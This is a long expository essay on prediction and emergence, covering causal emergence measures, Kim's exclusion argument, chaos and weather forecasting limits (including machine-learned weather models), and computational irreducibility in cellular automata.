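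Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the particle account is still an explanation, and that whether we prefer a general explanation to a detailed one depends on our interests. For prediction, each has an advantage. The geometrical explanation applies to wood and steel alike, and it makes it easy to work out that filing down the corners far enough would let the peg through. But it assumes that the peg and board stay rigid, so if someone heated the board until it softened, a forecaster would need to know about the material.

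James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance makes the idea of a sufficient summary more precise. Let X be a summary variable that affects an outcome E, and let Y be the finer detail. The detail is conditionally irrelevant if, once X is fixed, changing Y in any way compatible with X makes no difference to E:

P(E | do(X = x), do(Y = y)) = P(E | do(X = x))

Here do(X = x) means that someone sets X to the value x. In Putnam's example, X is the shape, size and rigidity of the peg and board, Y is the arrangement of their particles, and E is whether the peg goes through.

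Detail that is irrelevant to one outcome may matter for another. The speed of a jam's back edge depends only on the flow and density of traffic on either side, so once these are fixed it doesn't matter which driver is where. But the ring experiments suggest that small differences between drivers affect when the first wave forms.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's best-known objection to autonomous higher levels concerns causes. Suppose a driver sees brake lights, comes to believe that the car ahead is stopping, and presses the pedal. The belief could not have been different without some difference in the driver's brain. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then the state of the brain was enough to move the foot. The movement presumably did not have two independent sufficient causes, as a death does when two assassins shoot the victim at the same moment.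 So unless the belief is the brain state, it seems to play no part in causing the movement.

One objection is that if the exclusion argument shows that molecules rather than brain states have causal power, it also shows that particles rather than molecules have it, and so on down to a bottom level that may not exist. Kim answered that his argument concerns two properties of the same thing, not a whole and its parts. In a passage that Craver quotes, Kim notes that a ten-kilogram table has causal powers that none of its parts has. The exclusion argument therefore threatens higher levels of description, such as Marr's, more directly than it threatens Craver's levels of mechanism.

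Another reply identifies the cause by what made a difference. The driver's foot would still have moved if the driver had held the same belief through a slightly different pattern of firing neurons, but it would probably have stayed where it was without the belief. On this view, the belief is a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern, because the pattern includes details that didn't matter. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, list this sort of proportionality among the advantages that philosophers claim for higher-level explanations. But nobody can change a belief while holding the brain completely fixed, so an ordinary experiment can't separate their effects. Woodward responds that it is unreasonable to demand this when one variable depends on the other by its nature.

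The dispute matters less for prediction. Even if Kim is right, a belief may be an excellent predictor, just as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it. And even if he is wrong, the belief cannot be a better predictor than the complete brain state on which it depends. Let X be the complete state of a system, S any summary calculated from X, and Y a later outcome. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

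I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. The reason is simple. Anyone who has X can calculate S, and can then make every forecast that S allows.

A higher-level model can forecast better than a lower-level one only if the forecaster doesn't know the system's complete state, has a poor estimate of the rules that govern the system, or cannot do the lower-level calculation in time. All three are usually true for gases, brains and economies.

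### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed a measure on which a summary can nevertheless outscore the complete description. To calculate effective information, or EI, one imagines setting a system to each of its n possible states equally often, however often it would visit them by itself. EI is the mutual information between the chosen state and the state that follows:

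EI = H(next) − H(next | present)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely states has an entropy of 2 bits.

Consider a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it is equally likely to go to any of those three, including the one it is already in. If it is in state 4, it stays there.

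| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each is also the next state a quarter of the time, so H(next) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Three quarters of the time, the experimenter has chosen state 1, 2 or 3, and the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. After state 4 there is no uncertainty. Therefore

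H(next | present) = ¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0 = 1.19 bits

EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. Each state then always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, H(next) is 1 bit and H(next | present) is 0, so EI = 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than with the original four states, and Hoel and colleagues call such a gain causal emergence.

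One can also write EI as a product:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every state has only one possible successor and 0 when the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states are equally likely overall, and it rises as different states lead to the same few successors. The four-state chain has a determinism of 0.41 and no degeneracy, which gives 0.41 × 2 ≈ 0.81. Its summary has a determinism of 1 and no degeneracy, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. The summary scores higher because it transmits all the information it can, even though its maximum is lower.

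### What the higher number means

In this example, the summary forecasts as well as the full description, because the extra detail doesn't help. Someone who knows that the chain is in state 2 can be certain that it will next be in A, and so can someone who knows only that it is in A. Neither has any idea which of states 1, 2 and 3 will come next.

The gain of 0.19 bits arises because the two calculations describe different experiments. The chain starts in A three quarters of the time if the experimenter sets all four states equally often, but only half the time if the experimenter sets A and B equally often. The table gives the mutual information for both descriptions under each procedure.

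| How the experimenter sets the chain | Four-state description | Two-state summary |
|---|---|---|
| States 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B equally often (within A, states 1, 2 and 3 equally often) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Within each row, the descriptions score the same. The apparent advantage comes from comparing the four-state description in the first row with the summary in the second. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to this choice in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, arguing that the probabilities of the summary states should come from adding up the probabilities of the detailed states, as the data processing inequality assumes.

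In defence, Hoel argues that an experimenter should treat the states at each scale as equally available. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, one tries "on" and "off" without first counting the atoms in each. This is a reasonable way to measure the switch's control, but it means that EI measures the control available from a given set of options. Comparing two sets of options doesn't show which description forecasts the same experiment more accurately. Hoel separates causation from prediction. He accepts that someone with complete knowledge of the particles in a room could in principle predict the thermostat's reading, but argues that their exact arrangement was not necessary for that reading, since many other arrangements would have produced it.

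Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, doubts that the measure reveals any additional causal power. He uses a chain of eight states, seven of which lead at random to one another while the eighth leads only to itself. Grouping the seven raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. But the only way to put the chain into the grouped state is to put it into one of the seven, so every intervention on the grouped state is also an intervention on a detailed one. Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that only our description has improved. He still thinks the measure is useful for finding systems worth describing coarsely, and he connects it with Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns", regularities that allow a more efficient description than a list of every detail. Dewhurst's reading seems right for the four-state example.

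*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory, and a journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, followed in 2026. The revised score is determinism minus degeneracy, without the earlier factor log₂ n. The revision also divides the credit among scales along a path from fine to coarse, instead of selecting a single winning scale. For the four-state chain, the score is 0.41 at the finest scale, rises to 0.58 when states 1 and 2 are merged, and reaches 1 when state 3 is added to them. Each scale is credited with its increase over the previous one, so the finest gets 0.41, the middle one 0.17 and the coarsest 0.42.

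Hoel reports that gains on the new measure can persist when both scales use matching probabilities. This happens in the four-state chain because the measure divides the information each description carries by the most it could carry. If the experimenter sets all four states equally often, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, which is 41% of a four-state system's 2-bit capacity but 81% of a two-state system's 1-bit capacity. A higher score means that a description uses more of its capacity, which does not make its forecasts more accurate.

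*Consilience in Causation* presents evidence that more than a dozen measures of causation show similar gains, and that EI is the most conservative of them. This answers the objection that causal emergence appears only with one formula. But Hoel also says that all these measures combine the same two quantities, how sufficient a cause is for its effect and how necessary it is. Wimsatt thinks we should trust what we can detect in several independent ways, but he warns that methods that agree may not be independent. For example, designers of new IQ tests chose questions partly for their agreement with older tests, so the agreement between the tests was weaker evidence than it looked.

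The measure is also difficult to apply to large systems. There are 15 ways to group four states, 4,140 ways to group eight, and more than 50 trillion ways to group twenty, so researchers have to choose a grouping in advance or use shortcuts to search for one. *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes a study of protein networks from more than 1,800 species in which Klein and colleagues generally found greater causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This finding concerns how the networks are organised and does not test whether the coarser networks can be used to predict what a cell will do.

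### When a summary is enough to predict

A summary can forecast better when data are scarce. Suppose an observer has watched the four-state chain pass through states 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The observer has never seen what follows state 3, so a model with separate probabilities for each state offers no forecast. In the coarser description, A has followed A all five times, which suggests that A will come next. The four-state model requires estimating twelve independent probabilities, while the summary requires only two. Shmueli found that simpler models can have this advantage even when they are false, and the summary here is true.

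The forecast succeeds only because state 3 behaves like states 1 and 2. If state 3 had always led to state 4, the observer would have been wrong, for the reason that Kim gave about jade. Leaving out detail is easy, as Robertson and Wilson note, since one can get a coarser description just by dropping decimal places. The harder task is to find a summary whose next state depends on its present state and not on the discarded detail. If Xₜ is the complete state at time t and Sₜ is the summary, the condition is

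P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Xₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

This resembles conditional irrelevance, with the summary's own next state as the outcome. In a Markov chain, it holds if the detailed states within each group all have the same total probability of moving to any given group. Mathematicians call such a grouping lumpable. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to A with probability 1, so the grouping into A and B is lumpable.

Grouping states 1 and 2 together and states 3 and 4 together fails. From state 3, the chain remains in its group with probability 1/3, while from state 4 it always remains. Someone who knew only the group, and thought states 3 and 4 equally likely, would put the probability of remaining at 2/3, which is wrong for both states. The history of the summary would help, because a chain that has remained in that group for ten steps is almost certainly in state 4. A chain that began in state 3 would remain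 there that long only once in 59,049 tries. This suggests testing a summary by checking whether its past values improve a forecast that already uses its present value. If they do, the summary has left out something relevant.

A summary can meet the condition without any causal emergence. Hoel gives the example of eight states that never change, sorted into two groups of four. The groups predict their own future perfectly, but so do the eight states, and the measure shows no gain. The condition determines whether one can forecast the summary from itself, while a gain in EI or in the revised score reflects how noisy or redundant the finer description is.

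Real systems usually meet the condition only approximately. Suppose state 3 had a 3% chance of leading to state 4, with the other 97% divided equally among states 1, 2 and 3. Knowing that the chain was in state 3 would improve the forecast for the next step. But if the chain remained in A after that step, it would be equally likely to be in any of the three states, and knowing that it had been in state 3 would no longer help. Temperature works as a summary for a similar reason. Collisions between molecules scramble their individual motions much faster than the temperature of a room changes.

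Herbert Simon gave a reason to expect such summaries in living things too. In his parable, which Povich and Craver retell, one watchmaker builds stable components first and loses only a little work when interrupted, while another has to start over. Simon inferred that evolved systems tend to consist of parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other. Over longer periods, each part responds mainly to the overall behaviour of the others. Critics object that evolution does not assemble organisms piece by piece like watches, but modular systems may still be easier to repair and less likely to fail as a whole.

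A summary of traffic can meet the condition at some densities and fail it at others. On the ring in the Japanese stadium, the number of cars was enough to predict free flow when there were few cars. Near the critical density, however, a forecaster would at least have needed to know how speeds varied around the ring. A summary can also stop working when the parts adapt, as it did with the stadium's drivers, who were unusually cautious on the first day.

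## Why can weather not be forecast far ahead when its equations are known?

The atmosphere is complex but not adaptive. Clouds, winds and storms interact on scales from metres to thousands of kilometres, but air obeys the same physical laws whatever has happened to it, whereas drivers can become more cautious after a crash. Weather therefore shows how prediction can fail even when the rules never change.

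Meteorologists know the main equations well. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells. It starts from an estimate of each cell's present state and calculates the next state in steps of a few minutes or less, using approximations for anything smaller than a cell. Astronomers calculate Mars's future position from Newton's laws in a similar way. But forecasts of a particular day's weather are useful only up to about ten days ahead.

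### Lorenz's 1963 result

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the reason in a much simpler system. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, described a fluid heated from below with three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here x is how fast the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. The constants σ, r and b describe the fluid and the heating. Nothing in the equations is random, but for some values of the constants the solutions never repeat, and two solutions that start out almost identical become completely different later. Because observations of the weather always contain errors, Lorenz concluded that precise long-range forecasts were probably impossible.

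This behaviour is now called chaos. In a chaotic system, a small starting error δ grows on average to δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is a growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ, the forecast horizon T satisfies δe^(λT) = Δ, so

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecast that starts with a wind speed error of 1 m/s and becomes useless when the error reaches 16 m/s then has a horizon of four doublings, or eight days. Measuring the wind ten times as accurately adds ln 10/0.35, or about 6.6 days, and so does each further tenfold improvement. Adding a month would require measurements about 33,000 times as accurate. This is a severe practical limit, but under this formula, accurate enough measurements could extend the horizon to any length.

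The gain also depends heavily on the doubling time. In 1966, Jule Charney and others reported a doubling time of five days in an early global model. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would add almost 17 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to that study, although people often attribute it to Lorenz.

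### A horizon that no measurement can extend

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the forecast horizon might have a fixed limit. A thunderstorm changes completely within hours, while a winter storm takes days, so errors in small features grow faster. These errors then spread to progressively larger features. Finer observations extend the forecast, but each refinement adds less time than the last because the remaining errors are in even smaller features, which change faster still.

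How much faster small features change than large ones depends on how the wind's energy is distributed across sizes. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so that small features have a large k, and suppose that energy falls off as k^(−p). The typical speed of features of a given size is then proportional to k^((1−p)/2). The time they take to change is their size divided by their speed, so it is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). Observations give a p of about 5/3 for features smaller than about 400 km, so halving a feature's size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If p were 3, the factor would be 1, and small features would change no faster than large ones.

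Suppose that forecasters can observe everything at least 400 km across and nothing smaller, and that errors in 200-km features take two days to spoil a forecast of 400-km ones. If they could also observe 200-km features perfectly, errors would have to start in 100-km features and would take an extra 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 days. With ever finer observations, the total approaches

2 + 2(0.63) + 2(0.63)² + … = 2/(1 − 0.63) = 5.4 days

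| Smallest features observed | Horizon if p = 5/3 | Horizon if p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 2.0 days | 2 days |
| 200 km | 3.3 days | 4 days |
| 100 km | 4.1 days | 6 days |
| 50 km | 4.6 days | 8 days |
| 25 km | 4.9 days | 10 days |
| All sizes | 5.4 days | No limit |

Some meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this fixed limit. Lorenz's 1963 equations are chaotic but have no such limit because they contain no small scales from which errors could spread.

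The argument is less certain for the atmosphere as a whole. At scales above about 400 km, p is close to 3, so the gains need not shrink in the same way. Vonich and Hakim also cite criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the instability that produces winter storms, which Lorenz later acknowledged. Researchers have therefore looked for the limit in full weather models.

### Estimates from physics-based models

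Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran the European weather centre's model, with cells about 9 km wide, from six dates in 2015 and 2016. For each date they made ten forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as the error in current estimates of the weather. They then repeated the forecasts with differences a tenth as large. Because all the runs used the same model, any disagreement between them came from the starting states.

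With realistic errors, it took 10 to 12 days for the runs to differ as much as randomly chosen days. With errors a tenth as large, it took 14 to 15 days. In one run from these nearly identical starting points, the 15-day forecast was for slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States. In reality, northern Europe had a cold spell and most of the United States was close to normal.

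Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's starting errors would gain about two days, which implies the two-day doubling time used above. At a constant growth rate, errors a tenth as large would therefore gain 6.6 days, but in the simulations they gained only three to five. An equation that fits the results well shows why:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β represents new error from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. A forecast with no starting error would stay perfect if β were zero, but when β is above zero, error begins to grow at once, however good the starting state. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one ten-billionth into the fitted equation, the forecast horizon was hardly longer than with a starting error one tenth of today's.

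The forecast limit was under three days for features smaller than 200 km, under five for those smaller than 400 km and under ten for those smaller than 1,000 km. Lorenz's argument implies that the limit for 200-km features is 0.63 times the limit for 400-km ones, and the ratio of the first two figures is 0.6. These figures are rough upper bounds, so the match is only weak support for his argument.

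Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method, partly because weather models contain errors. Sun (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that model error is irrelevant to a limit that would remain even with a perfect model. That is true of the limit as defined, but the experiment measures the predictability of the model, which could differ from that of the atmosphere. One pair of runs in an American model with 3-km cells showed similar error growth, so the result is less likely to be specific to the European model.

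### What machine-learned models add

Machine-learned weather models are neural networks that take the state of the atmosphere and output its state some hours later. Feeding each output back in produces a longer forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report that these models, trained on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather, beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using far less computation. Forty years can be enough because a network can combine what it learns from many days and apply patterns from one region to another. An earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of it assumed that forecasters would look for a past day closely resembling today.

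Vonich and Hakim used such a network, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They started forecasts from the reconstructed weather at 732 times in 2020 and compared each with the actual weather over the next 14 days. They then traced the error back through the network and adjusted the starting state to reduce it. This resembles training, except that it changes the input instead of the weights. After many repetitions, the average error at ten days had fallen by 86%.

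They also tuned 61 of the starting states over 32 days. The resulting runs stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between the forecast and actual departures from normal conditions. The runs showed some detectable skill for 33 days.

Finding the starting states for these runs required knowing the following month's weather, so the runs are not forecasts. They were also scored mostly on the weather used to tune them. The states tuned over 14 days kept an advantage for about two weeks beyond that window. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those runs were still close to the real weather on day 14, and an ordinary forecast started that day would also have been useful for a while.

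The tuning may have corrected errors in the estimated starting weather, or it may have found inputs that compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the tuned input to another network, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and they conclude that the tuning did some of both. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the tuned input, so the comparison probably understates how much of the improvement came from correcting the starting weather.

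These networks may also be more predictable than the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny differences in starting conditions grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they extended the test to six models, including GraphCast and one that combines a network with physical equations. They used starting differences a thousandth the size of today's errors in starting conditions. In their most detailed physics-based simulation, the variance between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where rain was falling. None of the six models reproduced this consistently. Some showed no rapid growth, while in others it came from numerical noise, which in two cases disappeared when the researchers ran the model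 on a different kind of processor.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their runs matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the same model. They suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems, in which case the networks' lack of rapid error growth would be realistic. Selz and Craig consider the physics-based models more reliable on this question, because the networks give conflicting results and behave in physically inconsistent ways.

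Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for both the networks' accuracy and their slow error growth. They used another of Lorenz's systems, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of networks trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step. These simpler-input networks had apparently learned the average effect of the fast variables without forecasting each one. The coarser description forecasts better than the finer one here because the finer model is imperfect and its small errors spread.

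Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its 24-hour version stays useful for 9.3 days and its one-hour version for only 2.0 days, with errors that grow much faster. But the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, each with its own error, so the experiment with Lorenz's system is better evidence for the explanation.

A network can therefore forecast large-scale weather well and still be a poor guide to how predictable the atmosphere is. Vonich and Hakim's result weakens the case for a strict two-week limit, but it doesn't establish a longer one. The evidence for a longer limit would be stronger if researchers could find equally good starting states using only the observations available at the time.

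### From one forecast to many

Forecasters estimate the effects of starting errors, which they can't eliminate, by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of 50 runs predict rain in Paris next Tuesday, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. Forecasters are then predicting a distribution of possible outcomes rather than a particular event. For the percentages to be reliable, the runs must differ from one another about as much as they typically differ from the actual weather.

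Once a single forecast retains no information from its starting state, it is less accurate than forecasting the seasonal average. Suppose temperature varies around that average with variance V. The forecast is then like a randomly chosen day from the season, and the expected squared difference between two random days is 2V. Forecasting the average every time gives an expected squared error of only V, so the single forecast has an R² of 1 − 2V/V = −1. Averaging m such forecasts gives an expected squared error of V(1 + 1/m). The mean of 50 forecasts has an R² of −0.02, so it is almost as accurate as forecasting the seasonal average.

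Before that point, an ensemble can still provide useful information after its individual runs have become unreliable. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study by Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher that found ensemble forecasts had skill up to about 23 days ahead. Zhang and colleagues note that such long horizons apply to some large, slowly changing patterns, not to the weather at a given place and time.

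Xu and colleagues argue that if farmers need forecasts that are 80% accurate, and forecasts can be that accurate no more than ten days ahead, monthly forecasts would be of no value to them. This is true for a farmer who must know whether it will rain on a particular day. But a farmer choosing between two crops might benefit from learning that the chance of a dry month has risen from 30% to 50%.

### Why climate is a different target

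Climate is the distribution of weather over many years. Two solutions of Lorenz's 1963 equations can differ completely at any given moment and still spend the same share of their time in each kind of state. Those shares depend on the constants in the equations. For example, if r, which measures the heating from below, is less than 1, the fluid comes to rest wherever it starts. Similarly, we can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than next January because the Earth's tilt gives the city more sunlight in July.

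A forecast of the planet's average temperature can begin without any weather at all. Over the long run, the Earth must radiate about as much energy as it absorbs:

S(1 − a)/4 = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ T⁴

Here S is the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 1,361 watts per square metre, a is the fraction it reflects, about 0.3, and T is the temperature in kelvins at which it radiates. The result is 255 K, or −18 °C. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer on average, mainly because greenhouse gases and clouds absorb heat on its way out. In *Lightning in a Bottle* (2014), the philosopher Jonathan Lawhead builds up a climate model from this sort of balance. He also argues that feedbacks and chaos limit what any one climate model can do, and that scientists should use many models, each for a narrow range of questions.

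Climate forecasts therefore have their own difficulties. The effect of more carbon dioxide depends partly on how clouds respond, and regional rainfall depends on changes in the winds. The oceans and other slow parts of the system are also affected by their starting state for much longer than the air is.

Machine-learned models face an additional problem, because a warmer climate will include conditions that are rare or absent in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that networks can closely reproduce the climate statistics of their training simulations. But they also cite studies in which weather networks failed to forecast unprecedented extremes, and simplified data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to an outside influence. Reproducing the present climate is therefore weak evidence that a network can predict the effect of changing it.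 Even a perfect climate model could only predict the climate for a given level of emissions, and people may change their emissions in response to its forecasts.

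## If every rule of a system is known, must it still be run to see what it does?

Weather forecasts go wrong partly because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. Cellular automata don't have this problem. They are grids of cells that all follow the same simple rule, and anyone can write down both the rule and the starting state exactly. A computer can find any later state by applying the rule repeatedly. Much quicker methods are known for some automata but not for others.

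The simplest are the 256 elementary cellular automata, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram began to catalogue in the 1980s. Each is an endless row of cells that are either live (1) or dead (0). All the cells update at once, and a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have 2³ = 8 possible arrangements, and a rule gives a new state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight new states as a binary number. For example, the rule with new states 01101110 is Rule 110, because 01101110 is 110 in binary.

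| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### A rule with a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell's new state is the sum of its two neighbours' states, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Pascal's triangle grows in nearly the same way, since each number in it is the sum of the two above. If the row starts with a single live cell, the live cells after t steps therefore match the odd numbers in row t of the triangle. For a cell x places to the right of the start, with t + x even and x between −t and t, the state is

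s(x, t) = C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. All other cells are dead. After four steps, for example, the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the two outermost cells are live.

A theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878 makes it unnecessary to calculate the coefficient. It implies that C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. One million is 11110100001001000000 in binary. For the middle cell after a million steps, k is 500,000, which has a 1 in a place where one million has a 0, so the cell is dead. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates, while this method takes 20 digit comparisons. The theorem also implies that exactly 128 cells are live at that step, because one million has seven 1s in binary and 2⁷ = 128.

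The shortcut works for other starting rows too, because the patterns from separate live cells add together. After a million steps, a cell is live if an odd number of 128 particular cells were live at the start.

### Two rules without a known one

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. It starts with 1 if the cell, its right neighbour or both are live, and 0 otherwise, then adds the left neighbour's state, again counting 1 + 1 as 0. From a single live cell, the middle cell goes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues so irregularly that Wolfram's software Mathematica has used the rule to generate random numbers.

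The "or" in Rule 30 means that patterns no longer add up, so the method for Rule 90 fails, but another method might work. Patterns don't add up under Rule 128 either, yet it has an easy shortcut. Under that rule, a cell is live after t steps only if it and the t cells on each side were all live at the start. Wolfram has offered $30,000 in prizes for solving three problems about Rule 30.

Under Rule 110, small patterns travel across a repeating background and collide. Matthew Cook used these collisions to imitate a simple machine called a cyclic tag system. The machine has a string of symbols and a repeating list of shorter strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol and turns to the next entry on the list. If the deleted symbol was a Y, it adds that entry to the end of the string. Such machines can carry out any computation, so Rule 110 can too, which makes it universal. *Self-replication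 and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the construction works only for certain machines and carefully arranged starting rows.

### Three claims about irreducibility

Wolfram (1985) observed in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that one can always calculate a system's behaviour by simulating every step. Physicists usually look for a shorter calculation, such as a formula for a planet's orbit. Wolfram argued that such a shortcut works only if the physicist's calculation is more sophisticated than the system's own behaviour. No computer can compute more than a universal system can, so he concluded that universal systems have no general shortcut. He called a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its later state much faster than working through its steps. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, he treated irreducibility as a very general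 phenomenon in nature.

This thesis combines a claim about questions with no time limit, a claim about speed and a claim about nature, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim about unlimited time is proved for Rule 110. A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, and the standard example is whether a given program will ever halt. Because Rule 110 can run any program, some questions about its future are undecidable too. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out that the automaton itself never halts, so these questions must concern its cells, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore extended this kind of result to mechanics by showing that a single particle moving in three dimensions can imitate a universal computer. Questions about the particle's long-term path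 are therefore undecidable even if its starting position is known exactly. This limit is stronger than the one chaos sets, because better measurements extend how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted. But the particle's position has to encode the computer's whole memory, so the result depends on unlimited precision.

Undecidability does not apply to finite runs. Under any rule, one can find the state of a cell after a million steps by running the rule that far. Undecidability does not apply to a closed ring of n cells either, because the ring has only 2ⁿ possible states and must eventually repeat itself.

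The claim about speed has been partly proved. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Predicting a cell after t steps is in P because running the rule takes about t² updates. "P-complete" means that, in addition, every other problem in P can be translated into a question about Rule 110 with little computation. Universality alone would not guarantee P-completeness, because Rule 110 might have needed exponentially many steps to simulate another computer.

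If a computer with many processors could predict any cell of Rule 110 in a number of rounds that grew only as a power of log t, it could do the same for every problem in P. Such a speed-up exists for Rule 90, since the computer could add the 128 relevant cells in pairs and finish in seven rounds. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P have no such speed-up (P ≠ NC), but this has not been proved. Even if it is true, it would not rule out a method that predicts a million steps in a thousand rounds, so it is weaker than Wolfram's thesis. It also concerns the hardest starting rows, and others can be easy to predict. For example, a row of dead cells stays dead under Rule 110.

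The claim that most complex systems in nature are irreducible is a conjecture, which Wolfram based largely on watching simulations of automata. In his book, available on the Wolfram Science site, he says only that he suspects human thought is often irreducible. Others have applied the idea more widely, including as an argument against trying to interpret AI systems. The proofs for Rule 110 give the conjecture limited support, because they depend on starting rows designed to act as a computer. A natural system might be able to run any program in principle but never get into a state in which it does.

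### Emergence as the need to simulate

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) used the same idea to define a kind of emergence. He calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules and starting conditions of the parts, but only by simulation. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are.

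Some patterns in Life never change, while others grow for ever. The R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, expands wildly and throws off gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. It would grow for ever if it kept producing gliders, but people found by running it that it settles down after 1,103 steps. By contrast, no simulation is needed for an automaton in which every cell always becomes live, an example from Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*.

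According to Bedau, weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. Even an enormously fast calculator would have to derive a weakly emergent property step by step. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Jessica Wilson and others that a definition based on what one can derive describes our knowledge, not the world. Huneman (2008) answers in *Emergence Made Ontological* that whether a simulation can be compressed does not depend on anyone's mental abilities.

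Huneman's answer seems right, but it makes weak emergence hard to establish in any single case. Conway proved that Life is universal, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. But this doesn't show that the R pentomino in particular must be run to see what it does. Bedau says only that running it is the only known way to find out.

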